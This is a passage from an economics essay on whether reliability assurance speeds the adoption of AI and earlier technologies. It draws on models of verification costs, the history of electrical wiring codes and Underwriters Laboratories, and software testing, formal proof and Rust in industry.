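| 0.5 | no tasks | 0 | 35% of tasks | 0.18 |
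| 1 | all or none (equally good) | 0 | 61% | 0.34 |
| 2 | all tasks | 0.50 | 88% | 0.55 |

Below the threshold, calibration and capability are complements, because a slightly better AI benefits calibrated users at once but not blind users, who still won't adopt it. Above the threshold they are substitutes, and at *R* = 2 calibration adds only 0.05. Checking tax returns followed the same pattern, although checking catches errors afterwards, while calibration helps users avoid tasks where errors are likely.

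Calibration can also raise or lower how much people use AI. At *R* = 0.5, it raises use from zero to about a third of tasks. At *R* = 2, it reduces use by an eighth, because the user stops giving the AI work it does badly. Perfectly successful assurance research could therefore reduce the measured use of AI in fields where people already rely on it for everything.

Gans identifies another way evidence about reliability could speed adoption. Cautious users try the AI only on tasks they already trust it with. If a new version becomes reliable at foreign-income returns, the accounting firm will not discover this, because it never lets the agent do any. The firm gains nothing from the improvement until somebody tests the agent on such returns, which an outside tester could do without putting a client at risk.

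The model isn't based on data, and some of its assumptions favour assurance. It assumes that calibrated users get a perfect signal for free, but real confidence scores are imperfect and cost money to develop. Its analysis of how users learn also assumes that a new version is never worse at anything. Users who doubt this have good reason to repeat their tests after every update, which slows adoption and makes assurance more expensive.

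### Deployment without checking

For Gans's blind user, poor information below the threshold means no adoption. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy the AI anyway. In their model, more computing power makes automation cheaper but not human verification, which costs

*w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time before an error shows up and *S* is the checker's experience. An error in a tax return may come to light only in an audit years later, so *t* is large. More experienced checkers are faster, but they can still cost more. One who works twice as fast for three times the wage raises the cost of a check by half.

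Automation may also reduce the supply of checkers. Junior accountants learn to spot errors by preparing routine returns. If an agent prepares them, fewer juniors become experienced enough to check its work. If the cost of a check doubles to €40 as a result, checking pays only when the agent's accuracy is between 70% and 96%, instead of 60% and 98%. Catalini and colleagues think that simulated practice could replace some of the lost training, but firms have little reason to pay to train workers whom competitors can hire away.

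Catalini and colleagues write that a shortage of checkers "does not stop deployment", because the firm that deploys an unchecked system often bears only part of the harm. Suppose the accounting firm pays €100 of the €1,000 that an error costs, and its clients bear the rest. At 90% accuracy, unchecked use gains the firm an average of €80 a return and loses its clients €90, so together they are €10 worse off than without the agent. A check would save the firm only €9 on average, so it won't pay €20 for one, although checking would leave the firm and its clients together €60 better off than without the agent.

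In this case scarce assurance lowers the quality of diffusion more than its speed. Research that halves the cost of a check to €10 changes nothing. If the cost falls to €8, the firm starts checking, and the share of returns with undetected errors falls from 10% to 1%, but the firm does not give the agent any more work. Had it been liable for the full €1,000, it would have used the agent only with checks, and only if a check cost less than €80. The same research can therefore raise adoption in a firm that bears the whole cost of its errors and merely make existing use safer in one that does not. (How total harm changes as use grows is a separate question.)

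Catalini and colleagues' own account of early adoption complicates their case. They observe that the first AI products to spread widely were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. If these products spread first because they were easy to check, adoption was probably delayed where checking was harder. They expect competition to overcome the delay, but their model does not estimate how long that takes.

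### Can AI check AI?

Using another AI system to check the work gets cheaper as computing power grows, but Catalini and colleagues object that two systems with similar designs and training tend to make the same mistakes. If an agent misreads a tax rule and produces a plausible but wrong return, a checker that misreads the same rule will approve it.

Suppose an AI check costs €1 and, like the accountant, catches 90% of errors in trials on unrelated material. If it catches the same share of errors in the agent's returns, the fully liable firm gains €79 per return when the agent is 90% accurate. But if half of the agent's errors come from blind spots the checker shares, the checker catches only 45% of the errors, and the gain falls to €34.

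The firm would also misread the results. The checker flags 4.5% of all returns. Because the firm believes the checker catches nine errors in ten, it concludes that 5% of returns contained errors and that 0.5% got through undetected. In fact, 5.5% got through, eleven times as many. Catalini and colleagues call this a false-confidence trap, because the work looks well verified in the firm's records while its actual quality gets worse.

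This is a strong argument against trusting the checker's figures but a weaker one against using the checker, because a gain of €34 is still better than the €10 loss from unchecked use. In this example, the AI check is worth having if it shares less than about 88% of the agent's blind spots, and it is better than the accountant if it shares less than about 21%. A firm could estimate the overlap by having accountants examine a random sample of the returns the checker approved.

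### What would separate the two models

Both models allow AI use to rise when checking becomes cheaper, Gans's for users below the threshold and Catalini and colleagues' for firms under strict liability, so such a rise would not show which model is right. Finding firms that use unreliable AI would not be enough either, because Gans also predicts over-adoption when managers rely on benchmarks that, like the engineer's 5-metre average, understate the errors their staff will meet. Workers may add to the problem by giving the AI too much work, because this saves them effort while the firm bears the cost of errors.

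The models differ in what a firm should do when it learns its AI's actual error rate. Suppose a tester tells accounting firms how often their agent makes errors on their own returns, and the rate is higher than they thought. If they adopted the agent by mistake, as in Gans's model, they should cut back or start checking, since they are losing money themselves. If they adopted it because clients bear most of the harm, they should change little in response to the information but a lot if they are made liable. *Counting the Bandages* suggests a similar design for experiments with individual workers, in which researchers vary the stakes or tell participants the error rate.

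Observational data could also help tell the two models apart. AI might do two tasks equally well, but with errors that show up within a day in the first and take years to show up in the second. Gans's model implies that firms hand over less of the second task, because its errors are harder to verify and users should tolerate fewer of them. Catalini and colleagues' model implies that firms hand over about as much of both, and that more errors come to light later in the second. A researcher would need to know how much work each firm delegates, how much of it anyone checks and which errors surface years afterwards.

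## Electrification: wiring codes, testing laboratories and factory redesign

Such records will take years to build up for AI, but the switch to electricity is already complete. It took American factories more than forty years. Early electrical faults started fires, and insurers responded with rules, inspections and a testing laboratory. If assurance speeds the spread of a general purpose technology, there should be some sign of it in the history of electrification.

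### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned metal shafts along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks of this system. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Fire could also spread between floors through the holes made for the belts.

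Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, and at first they just replaced the engine with a motor. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. In the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft, so that one department could run while the others stood still. Unit drive, with a motor on every machine, became the most common arrangement only in the late 1910s and the 1920s.

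Energy savings were too small to explain the change. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power was usually no more than about 3% of production costs, so it saved less than 1% of those costs. Factories gained more from redesigning the building and its layout. Without overhead shafts, managers could put machines in the order of the work and move materials by crane, and builders could use lighter roofs. Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers.

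Crocker summarised the experience of firms that had chosen electricity, so the figures may overstate its benefits. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, has better evidence, from North Carolina factory records between 1905 and 1926. Manufacturers who electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those who did not. Studies like this are rare because the original census returns no longer exist.

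A motor alone brought few of these gains. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Power companies also helped, and from 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering work for free. This is all co-invention in the ordinary sense, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg used the electric motor as an example when they set out their model.

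Factory electrification was also slow. Electric motors made up less than 5% of factory power capacity in 1899 and 53% in 1919. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to old factories that still worked well enough. Suppose a mill with shafts costs $100,000 a year to run, while a new electric mill would cost $85,000 a year to run, plus $25,000 a year for the building and machines. The owner of the old mill saves $10,000 a year by keeping it, because the money that went into it is already spent. Someone with no mill would have to pay for a building either way. If a new mill with shafts cost $22,000 a year on top of its running costs, its total would be $122,000 a year, so they would choose the electric mill at $110,000.

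In this example, a certificate that made electric mills less likely to burn down would change the first owner's mind only if it were worth more than $10,000 a year. The second owner would choose electricity even without one. Assurance can speed adoption only among people who are nearly indifferent, and many owners were probably far from indifferent while their old mills were still serviceable.

The price of power also mattered. According to David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, the real price fell by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902 and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Firms then built many new factories in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity, which had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright credit electricity with only part of this growth,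 because employers were also reorganising work in response to the end of mass immigration from Europe and a sharp rise in wages.

### Fires and the first rules

Electric lighting reached factories before electric power did, and it soon caused fires. According to *NEC History*, a short chronology of the American wiring code, one insurer had counted 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills by 1881. In March 1882, the trade paper *American Machinist* printed a warning about the fire risk.

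People who sold electric light responded by pointing to the dangers of gas. In December 1882 Edison Electric Light Co sent out a bulletin counting 78 deaths and 2,571 fires from gas. Far more buildings had gas, so the count is weak evidence about which was safer. Still, the alternative to a faulty new technology may be a faulty old one, and a buyer could reasonably accept some risk from wiring to be rid of the risk from gas.

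Insurers had to pay for the fires, so they began to write wiring rules and employ inspectors. One inspector, William Merrill, was a young electrical engineer at the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers. He proposed that the Board test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the Board rejected the idea.

Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of the company Merrill later founded, describes miles of wiring beside walls of plaster and jute at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. Insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. They brought Merrill from Boston to inspect the wiring and then wrote the policies, "at least in part" because of the inspections.

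If that account is right, it is a clear case of assurance making a large deployment possible. However, it comes from an interested party, and the fair's director had also strengthened the fire brigade and the water supply, which may have reassured the insurers just as much. UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, published by one of the company's successor organisations, reports that the fair had no major electrical fire, while Popular Electronics' *Behind the UL Label* (1955) describes fires from lamps and wiring as "commonplace" there. These accounts could both be true if the fires were small. Even the authorised history acknowledges that electrical fires persisted.

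In 1894, with money from insurers and some manufacturers, Merrill opened a testing laboratory above a fire patrol station in Chicago. It later became Underwriters Laboratories. Its first official report was on an asbestos paper sold as fireproof insulation. Merrill found that the paper was fireproof but could not count as an electrical insulator. In 1895 the laboratory completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test.

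Insurers and electrical companies agreed on a common wiring code in the early 1890s, but the joint body that drafted it never met again. According to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC History and Purpose*, the insurers published their own national code in March 1893. The power companies' association had another, and by the middle of the decade there were five. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor notes that they were incompatible, which made it hard to design products or train electricians for a national market.

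In March 1896 insurers, power companies, manufacturers, architects and fire officials met in New York to merge the existing wiring codes. According to the minutes of this National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, C. H. Wilmerding, president of the power companies' association, complained that companies like his were often told to throw out a large stock of material because the rules no longer allowed it.

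The result was the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897, which covered everything from power stations to ships. Many of its rules were specific. Generators had to be kept away from flammable gas and flying fibres. The wires to a motor had to be able to carry at least 50% more current than its rating called for, to allow for inevitable overloading. Every motor needed a name-plate showing its maker and rating.

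### How a rule reached a building owner

The code affected owners mainly through fire insurance, since it was not a law. Suppose a shopkeeper insures a building for $20,000, and the insurer charges 1% a year if the wiring meets the rules and 1.5% if it does not. Complying saves the shopkeeper $100 a year, so a $300 upgrade to the wiring would pay for itself in three years. If the insurer refuses to cover bad wiring at all, the owner has even less choice.

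The shopkeeper cannot judge wires inside a wall, so the insurer sends an inspector with a copy of the code. The inspector can easily see that a circuit has a fuse, but it is hard to tell whether the fuse will work. The 1897 code therefore required many parts to be "approved", including fuses, wire coverings and some motor cases. Someone had to approve these parts, and when a part is mass-produced it makes sense to test the design once rather than in every building.

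Merrill's laboratory did these tests, and in 1906 it introduced a label for products that passed. The label let contractors and inspectors rely on the tests without knowing anything about them. Manufacturers paid for the test whether or not their product passed, and about half of the products submitted did. The laboratory also sent inspectors to the factories, because a good sample does not guarantee that later ones will be as good.

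Fire insurers could overcome the underfunding of general testing methods. A company that insures thousands of buildings saves money on each fire prevented, so it can justify paying for research that no shopkeeper would fund. The same arrangement might suit AI. In one letter, Merrill put the fire insurers' contribution at a quarter of a million dollars. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' funding, and the laboratory separated its finances from the insurers' national board in 1917.

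Insurers could not enforce wiring rules on everyone. Morris Mead, who ran electrical inspection in Pittsburgh, told the 1896 conference that insurers' boards could enforce the rules in some places, while others needed a city ordinance. Massachusetts already required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. William Brophy, a Boston inspector, said that established firms were willing to follow the rules and that the trouble came from people who charged less than proper work cost and hid their work from inspectors. Rules that raise the price of proper work can slow adoption among careful buyers without affecting the cheapest and most dangerous work.

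### Whether the rules sped adoption

The best evidence that wiring codes helped electricity spread is that the people who sold electricity wanted them. The National Electric Light Association, which represented the power companies, began working for uniform rules in 1890 and called the 1896 conference. Its members presumably expected to gain. But Wilmerding was complaining that the rules kept changing, and he could have made the same complaint about rules that did nothing for safety. With one code in place of five, a manufacturer could make a single design for the whole country. That probably lowered costs and helped electricity spread, but through standardisation rather than greater confidence in the product.

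There is a little evidence on insurance terms. Devine reports that many manufacturers paid lower fire premiums after they installed group drive, citing an 1898 booklet by Westinghouse, which sold electric motors. The discount was given because electric drive removed the need for holes in the floors, which made a fire less likely to spread, and not because the wiring was good. The wiring rules may still have helped indirectly, since insurers might not have offered the discount if they had thought the wiring itself was dangerous, but this is a guess.

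Buyers sometimes paid more for machines that were safer by design. In 1893 a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, chose General Electric's bid even though it was the most expensive. The company's alternating-current motors did not throw sparks, which mattered in a building full of lint. They also hung from the ceiling and took up no floor space, so it is unclear how much of the extra price was for safety. In the terms of the economic models, the sparkless motor was an improvement in the core technology that made some of the surrounding precautions unnecessary.

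By its own count, Underwriters' Laboratories issued about 50 million labels a year in 1915 and about 50 million a month in 1923. This growth doesn't by itself show that the labels influenced buyers, because sales of electrical goods were growing quickly, and more sales would mean more labels even if buyers ignored them. The labels also covered non-electrical products. The company had publicity in mind as well. It held the copyright to *Symbol of Safety* (1923), a book about its work, and let newspapers and magazines reprint any of it.

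However, electricity spread while fires were common. The Edison company's bulletin of December 1882 listed the Grinnell Mill and included an endorsement from the Wamsutta plant, both in New Bedford, Massachusetts. New England textile mills were using electric light shortly after an insurer had counted 23 fires in similar mills. We can't tell from a seller's list of satisfied customers how many other owners were too frightened to buy, but the list does rule out the strongest version of the claim, that nobody would adopt electricity until someone had made it safe.

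The order of events is less help than it seems.

| Year | Electric share of factory power capacity | State of assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Well under 0.5% | No uniform national rules |
| 1899 | Just under 5% | National wiring code two years old |
| 1909 | 25% | Product labels three years old |
| 1919 | 53% | Separate code on danger to people in use on trial |
| 1929 | 78% | |

Nearly all of the growth in electricity's share came after the 1897 code, which fits the idea that the code helped. But the share grew roughly tenfold or more in the ten years to 1899 and only about fivefold in the next ten, so proportional growth slowed after the code. Successful technologies often spread this way, growing fast from a tiny base and then making larger but proportionally slower gains. Figures ten years apart are too sparse to show whether the code changed how fast electricity spread.

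The 1897 rules were mainly about fire. NIST's *National Electrical Safety Code*, meant to protect workers and the public from injury, came later still and ran alongside the fire code. NIST (1918), then called the Bureau of Standards, reported that many public bodies and power companies were still adopting it on trial. About half of factory power was already electric by then, so factories had not waited for this kind of assurance, at least.

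Historians of the factory barely mention wiring codes or testing laboratories. Devine attributes the slow spread of unit drive to the debate over its merits, the need to redesign machines and the late arrival of cheap power from utilities. David lists "new regulatory frameworks" among the things a new general purpose technology needs, but does not discuss wiring rules. David and Wright instead describe how state regulation freed power companies from town governments and let them build large regional networks.

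This omission is evidence against a large effect in factories, but the effect may have been larger in shops and homes. Shopkeepers and families could not hire an engineer to judge the wiring, as a big manufacturer could, so an inspector's approval or a label should have mattered more to them. The standard history of electrification is about factory power, while much of the 1897 code is about wiring in ordinary buildings, so the history does not settle how much the code mattered in those buildings.

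Even a complete record of American electrification would not settle whether assurance sped it up. The wiring rules, cheaper power, better motors and the building boom of the 1920s all came within a few decades, and we cannot observe the same country without the rules. The history does show that electricity could start to spread without much assurance, and that assurance did not remove the main obstacle in factories. We cannot tell from it how much slower the spread would have been without inspectors and labels. David gives a similar warning about comparing electricity with computers, since two technologies can spread at the same rate for different reasons.

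Local differences in inspection could provide a better test. Massachusetts cities had to appoint wire inspectors, so a historian could compare the number of new electrical connections before and after the law with the number in similar cities in states that had no such law. Insurers' records might show whether premiums fell where inspection began. But a state may have passed its law because electricity was already spreading quickly and starting fires, in which case adoption would have caused the inspections. The historian would therefore need places where inspection arrived early or late for some unrelated reason, such as an insurers' board's territory happening to end at a county line.

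## Computing and software engineering: conversion costs, testing and proof

Business computing is much better documented than electrification. Every year from 1984, the market research firm Computer Intelligence Infocorp asked the managers of large computer centres which machines and programs they ran. Greenstein and Bresnahan used the answers to study why American organisations were slow to move from mainframes to client/server systems, and based their account of co-invention on the findings.

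### From mainframes to client/server systems

In the 1980s, a firm's mainframe, a large central computer, might have stored the payroll records, run every program that used them and sent the results to simple terminals on clerks' desks. In a client/server system, each clerk has a personal computer, the client, which runs the data-entry program and sends changes to a smaller shared machine, the server, which updates the records. The trade press expected firms to switch quickly, because the new systems were supposed to offer the power of a mainframe with the ease of use of a PC.

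Greenstein and Bresnahan followed 12,545 sites that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60% of all such sites in the United States. By the end of 1994, 60% of the sites they followed had bought hardware that could work as a server (42% on a stricter definition), but only 15% had got rid of their last mainframe. The true shares may be a little higher, because some sites dropped out of the survey.

The statistical model estimates how long different kinds of site waited before buying a server and before removing their last mainframe. A site that had not acted by 1994 counts as having waited at least until then. To describe the sites, Greenstein and Bresnahan used 1989 data on size, industry and the thirty or so programs each manager considered most important. A large share of scientific programs suggested a simple organisation, such as a laboratory running simulations. Many database and communications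 programs, especially alongside software the site had written itself, suggested that people's jobs were built around the computer, as at a bank with cash machines.

Sites with complicated systems were the last to move from mainframes to servers, even though they had the most to gain because their staff were the most frustrated with mainframes. This is what one would expect if conversion costs, rather than benefits, decided the order. A site where a quarter of the programs were scientific bought its first server about 13% sooner than an otherwise similar site with none. The difference in waiting time between scientific sites and sites running complex programs of their own was more than 25%. Engineering industries moved first, and banks, insurers and state and local governments moved last.

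Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Site size made no clear difference. Sites that relied on software from their mainframe's manufacturer started late but did not finish late, so the manufacturers had not locked them in permanently. At complex sites, a typical increase in the share of software written in-house delayed the start by 10 to 15% but did not delay the removal of the last mainframe. This counts against the idea that computer departments resisted change to protect their own position, because they should then have kept their mainframes longer too.

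These results explain the order in which sites moved better than they explain the total delay. Greenstein and Bresnahan inferred the cost of converting from the kinds of site that moved late, without measuring it directly. In comments printed with the paper, Ken Flamm asked how anyone could judge that inference without data on the costs. Flamm and the other commentator, David Brownstone, pointed out that the study has no prices for hardware or software. Brownstone added that waiting may have been sensible, because the tools were improving every year and a firm that expected better ones had good reason to delay.

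### How much of the cost was reliability

A firm that changes its computer system has to reorganise work around the new system and check that it works. Greenstein and Bresnahan write mostly about reorganisation, such as new job definitions and programs that staff have to rewrite, but they also describe a cost that is almost purely about reliability. Firms often ran the old and new systems side by side until they were sure the new one worked. This was common for the most critical programs, and it could mean paying twice, for many months, for computers and software that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

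Suppose a bank's old system costs $300,000 a year to run, and the bank keeps it going for eight months after the new one starts. The overlap costs $200,000. A method that could show in two months that the new system was reliable would save $150,000. Some banks that were unwilling to pay for the longer overlap might then convert.

How often firms did this is uncertain. Greenstein and Bresnahan count an overlap when a site's computing capacity rises one year and falls the next. About 10 to 11% of sites had an overlap in a typical year of the late 1980s, compared with about 8% in the 1990s. They had expected more overlaps in the 1990s, because moving to a new type of system is riskier than replacing one mainframe with another. They suggest there were fewer because new client/server programs were easier to develop. In their model, long overlaps also become rarer relative to short ones, but their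 raw counts show the opposite. Among sites that added servers and cut mainframe capacity, the share that left a year between the two steps rose from a quarter in 1989–91 to a half in 1992–94. Yearly hardware counts are also a crude measure of how cautious firms were.

The data do not distinguish the need for reliability from the need for reorganisation, because the same sites had both. A bank cannot tolerate an unreliable cash machine network, and it has also built jobs, branches and customer service around that network. Its large share of communications software is therefore a sign both that failures would be expensive and that reorganising would be hard, and the model cannot show which of the two made the bank wait.

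One hint that reliability mattered is that the rate at which sites removed their last mainframe accelerated faster than the rate at which they bought their first server. Greenstein and Bresnahan attribute this to client/server systems becoming more reliable and secure. If they are right, better reliability led to fuller adoption. But programmers' growing experience and better tools from software companies could also account for the acceleration. Reorganisation was probably a larger cost than unreliability, though the evidence is indirect. At complex sites, home-made software delayed the start of the switch but not its finish, which suggests that staff needed time to learn to rewrite it. Lasting distrust of the new machines should have delayed the finish too. But complex sites were still slower than scientific ones to remove their last mainframe, and either cost could explain that delay.

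### Finding faults earlier

Since the 1990s, software engineers have found cheaper ways to show that a new system works than running it beside the old one for a year. These methods could speed adoption by making faults cheaper to find, letting a firm change its own systems more freely, or giving outside buyers confidence in a product.

An automated test is a short program that runs another program and compares the result with the right answer. A test of a payroll system might enter ten hours at €20 and check that the pay comes to €200. With continuous integration, a computer builds the whole system and runs all the tests whenever a programmer submits a change. If a test fails, the newest change is probably the cause, and the programmer who wrote it still remembers the details. A team that tests once a month might have to search through a hundred changes by a dozen people.

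Simple tests miss many of the worst faults because these often appear only after something else has gone wrong. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025), in which Amazon's cloud computing business describes its own methods, cites 2014 research by Yuan and colleagues on failures in distributed systems, in which many computers work together. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had handled a minor error badly, and this triggered the failure. Engineers therefore cause minor errors on purpose, for example by shutting down a server, to see how the software responds. Amazon's shopping site ran 733 such experiments before its 2024 Prime Day sale. Amazon also runs whole distributed systems inside a simulator that controls the timing and order of every message, so engineers can find rare failures while they are still building the software and repeat them exactly.

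It is harder to show that all this testing raises output. The best-known data on software teams come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google Cloud research programme. Its four core measures are how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of changes cause a failure and how long it takes to recover. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* found that AI use was associated with faster delivery, which had not been the case a year earlier, but also with less stable software. Its explanation is that teams have adapted for speed, but the systems around them cannot yet manage so much change safely.

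That explanation is plausible, but the data behind it are correlations between survey answers. The report (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) used responses from nearly 5,000 people working in technology. One of its estimates, quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), compares two people with the same traits, environment and processes. The one who uses AI more reports better organisational performance and also more instability. Pressure to work quickly might lead firms both to use more AI and to release less stable software. Nathen Harvey of DORA told TechTarget that he was not surprised to see speed improve before stability, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second."

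The DORA figures are also becoming dated. In *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, Coelho (2026) interviewed a technology journalist who had reported that Google would no longer run the annual survey, so the 2025 edition may be the last. In that edition, 61% of developers had never used an AI agent.

More recent reports from individual companies show what happens to testing when AI makes code take much less work to write. In the same interview, Riggins quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September. The volume overwhelmed its continuous integration, and the company replaced Git, the standard tool for tracking changes, with its own system. Spotify's monthly changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes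 as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). At an unchanged failure rate, its failures would also have more than doubled, and the company responded to the increase by changing its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo faulty releases.

These cases support the idea that assurance becomes more valuable as AI becomes more capable. Both companies already had tests, and both had to improve their controls when AI multiplied the code to be checked. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarises similar evidence from CircleCI, which sells continuous integration. Across more than 28 million automated runs, average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but almost all of the gain went to the top 5% of teams. Most teams could write code faster but could not release it faster. Better testing may distinguish the top teams, but they probably also have better engineers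 and more money, and CircleCI has an interest in the testing explanation.

### Changing a system without breaking it

There is better evidence that assurance lets a firm change its own systems more freely. Engineers often leave slow or clumsy software alone because the risk of changing it is clearer to them than the benefit. A proof that the new version is correct removes much of that risk.

A test tries one case, whereas a proof covers every case that its specification describes. This matters most in distributed systems, where the order of events varies. Ten messages can arrive in about 3.6 million orders, and a test run tries one of them. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have written mathematical descriptions of their designs since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015). A program called a model checker then searches the possible sequences of events for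 one that breaks a rule, such as "no customer's data is ever lost".

Amazon used this method to change S3, its file storage service. S3 used to be "eventually consistent", meaning that someone who replaced a file and read it straight back might get the old version. Guaranteeing the new version required difficult changes to the index that tracks every file. The team modelled the design in P, a language made for this purpose, and found several faults before they reached the product. It also went ahead with optimisations that it would otherwise have considered risky.

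*Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* also gives two examples of modelling or proof helping to make software faster. In the Aurora database, several computers have to agree before a transaction becomes final. Engineers modelled the procedure for reaching agreement and found they could cut it from 2 round trips between computers to 1.5 without weakening any guarantee. Engineers also rewrote the code for RSA, a widely used encryption method, so that one of Amazon's processors could handle up to 94% more RSA operations a second, and they proved the new code correct. Fast cryptographic code is easy to get wrong, and a mistake could expose every customer, so the proof made it much easier to put the faster code into use.

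Writing the description helped, as did checking it. According to the account, engineers who have to set out a procedure precisely understand it better and notice steps they can remove. Some of the speed at Aurora may therefore have come from careful thought, which does not require a model checker, though few engineers would think so carefully about a procedure unless they had to.

Proof still takes a lot of skilled work. Amazon first used a language called TLA+, but turned to the P language because many of its engineers struggled with TLA+, which looks more like mathematics than programming. Bornholt and Warfield, two Amazon researchers, describe a dedicated group of scientists and engineers who build proof tools for S3. The company uses full proofs mainly for parts where a mistake would be very serious, such as the software that keeps one customer's programs apart from another's. A model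 checker examines a simplified design, not the running program, so in 2023 Amazon built a tool that compares a running system's records with the design. Few universities teach these methods, but the company expects AI assistants to make them easier to use.

Amazon is describing its own successes here. It reports "excellent returns" without giving a figure, and it does not count any proofs that took months and led to nothing. We also cannot tell how many of the optimisations its engineers would have made anyway. The Aurora and RSA cases show that proof can speed a system up, but not how often it does.

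Google's figures on the Android operating system include a comparison group. Most of Android's low-level code is in C and C++, which let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. Attackers can use such mistakes to take over a phone. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them through rules the compiler enforces before a program can run and checks that operate while it runs. In effect, every build gives the programmer a limited proof without the work of writing one.

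*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compared Rust and C++ changes made by Google's own Android developers, many of whom use both languages. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Undoing a change can hold up other teams and lead to an investigation, so the lower rate means less lost time as well as fewer faults.

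But developers did not choose the language at random. They may have used Rust for new components and C++ mainly to change old, tangled ones, where any change is more likely to cause problems. Matching changes by size does not correct for that. Rust also has features unrelated to memory that make errors less likely, so the memory checks may not account for the whole difference. Still, the share of Rust changes that developers had to undo kept falling as Rust became more common, and by 2025 Google was adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android. If Rust's early success had come only from the best programmers choosing it for the easiest jobs, its advantage should have shrunk as its use spread.

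It is also hard to tell how much time Google saved, because the charts of review times and undone changes have no units. If developers had to undo 8% of large C++ changes and 2% of large Rust ones, Rust would prevent six reversals per hundred large changes, but if the rates were 0.8% and 0.2%, it would prevent fewer than one.

The gain in security looks far larger. Vander Stoep reports about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines in Android's older C and C++ code. In about five million lines of Rust, Google had found one, or 0.2 per million lines, and fixed it before release. One case is too few for a reliable estimate, but even with four more the density would be 1 per million, a thousand times lower than in the older code. A more serious problem is that people have had many years to find faults in the C and C++ code and much less time with the Rust. That could exaggerate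 the difference considerably, though it is unlikely to account for most of a thousandfold gap.

The single fault was in a library for reading images. Android's memory manager surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which would have made the fault impossible to exploit. The guard pages also turned silent corruption into a visible crash, which helped engineers notice the fault. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler cannot check. Rust therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, the code that needs careful human review.

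Vander Stoep writes that improving security used to mean extra procedures, slower software or delayed features, but that with Rust the safer option is now also the faster one. This is the strongest evidence in software that assurance can pay for itself, although it again comes from the company that chose the technology. It also concerns only development costs. Lower costs may lead to better or cheaper phones, but the figures do not show that anyone bought an Android phone because of Rust.

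### Confidence for outside buyers

Online shopping is an obvious place to look for the effect of assurance on buyers. A card number sent over the web passes through many strangers' computers. In the mid-1990s Netscape, which made the most popular early browser, introduced encrypted connections. The shopper's browser and the shop's computer set up a shared secret key and use it to scramble the number, so that anyone who intercepts it can't read it. A certificate from an outside company confirms that the key belongs to the web address the shopper meant to visit.

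Encryption made it reasonable to enter a card number on a web page instead of reading it out over the telephone, and it is hard to imagine web commerce on its present scale without it. But we can't easily measure how much encryption raised sales. Popular browsers offered it before most people had ever shopped online, so there is no comparable group of shoppers who went without it. Faster connections and a growing number of shops would also have raised sales over the same years, even without encryption.

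Encryption also covered only some of the risk. Thieves could still steal card numbers from a shop's own computers, and a dishonest shop could get a certificate as easily as an honest one. A law from the 1970s protected American shoppers from most of these losses. It limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Suppose one purchase in a thousand leads to a fraud of $1,000. The expected loss is $1 per purchase, but the limit reduces the shopper's share to 5 cents, and the card company or the shop bears the rest.

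A shopper with that protection has little reason to care about encryption, so the two are substitutes for shoppers, but they are closer to complements for shops and card companies, because whoever has to pay for fraud has a reason to invest in preventing it. Fire insurers had the same incentive to make electrical wiring safer. Encryption may have helped web commerce mainly by making card companies and shops willing to take the risk, while shoppers relied on the card company's promise. But the $50 limit was in place long before the web, so we cannot infer the limit's effect from the growth of online shopping.

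Comparing debit cards with credit cards could show whether liability rules matter to shoppers. American law protects debit card users less, and they can lose up to $500 if they take more than two business days to report a card they know is lost or stolen. If the rules matter, people should be more reluctant to use debit cards online than in shops, and this gap should be larger than for credit cards. A researcher would have to allow for other differences between debit and credit card users, since people with only debit cards are often younger or poorer. Many banks have also promised more protection than the law requires, which would hide part of any effect.

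Cedar is the clearest attempt in business software to win outsiders' confidence with a proof. Amazon introduced it in 2023 as a language for writing rules about who may see or change what. A company might use it to ensure that only the payroll department can open salary records. Amazon proved that one version of Cedar has certain security properties, and it tests the faster version that customers use by checking that both give the same answers. It has published the proofs, tests and code so customers can check the work themselves.

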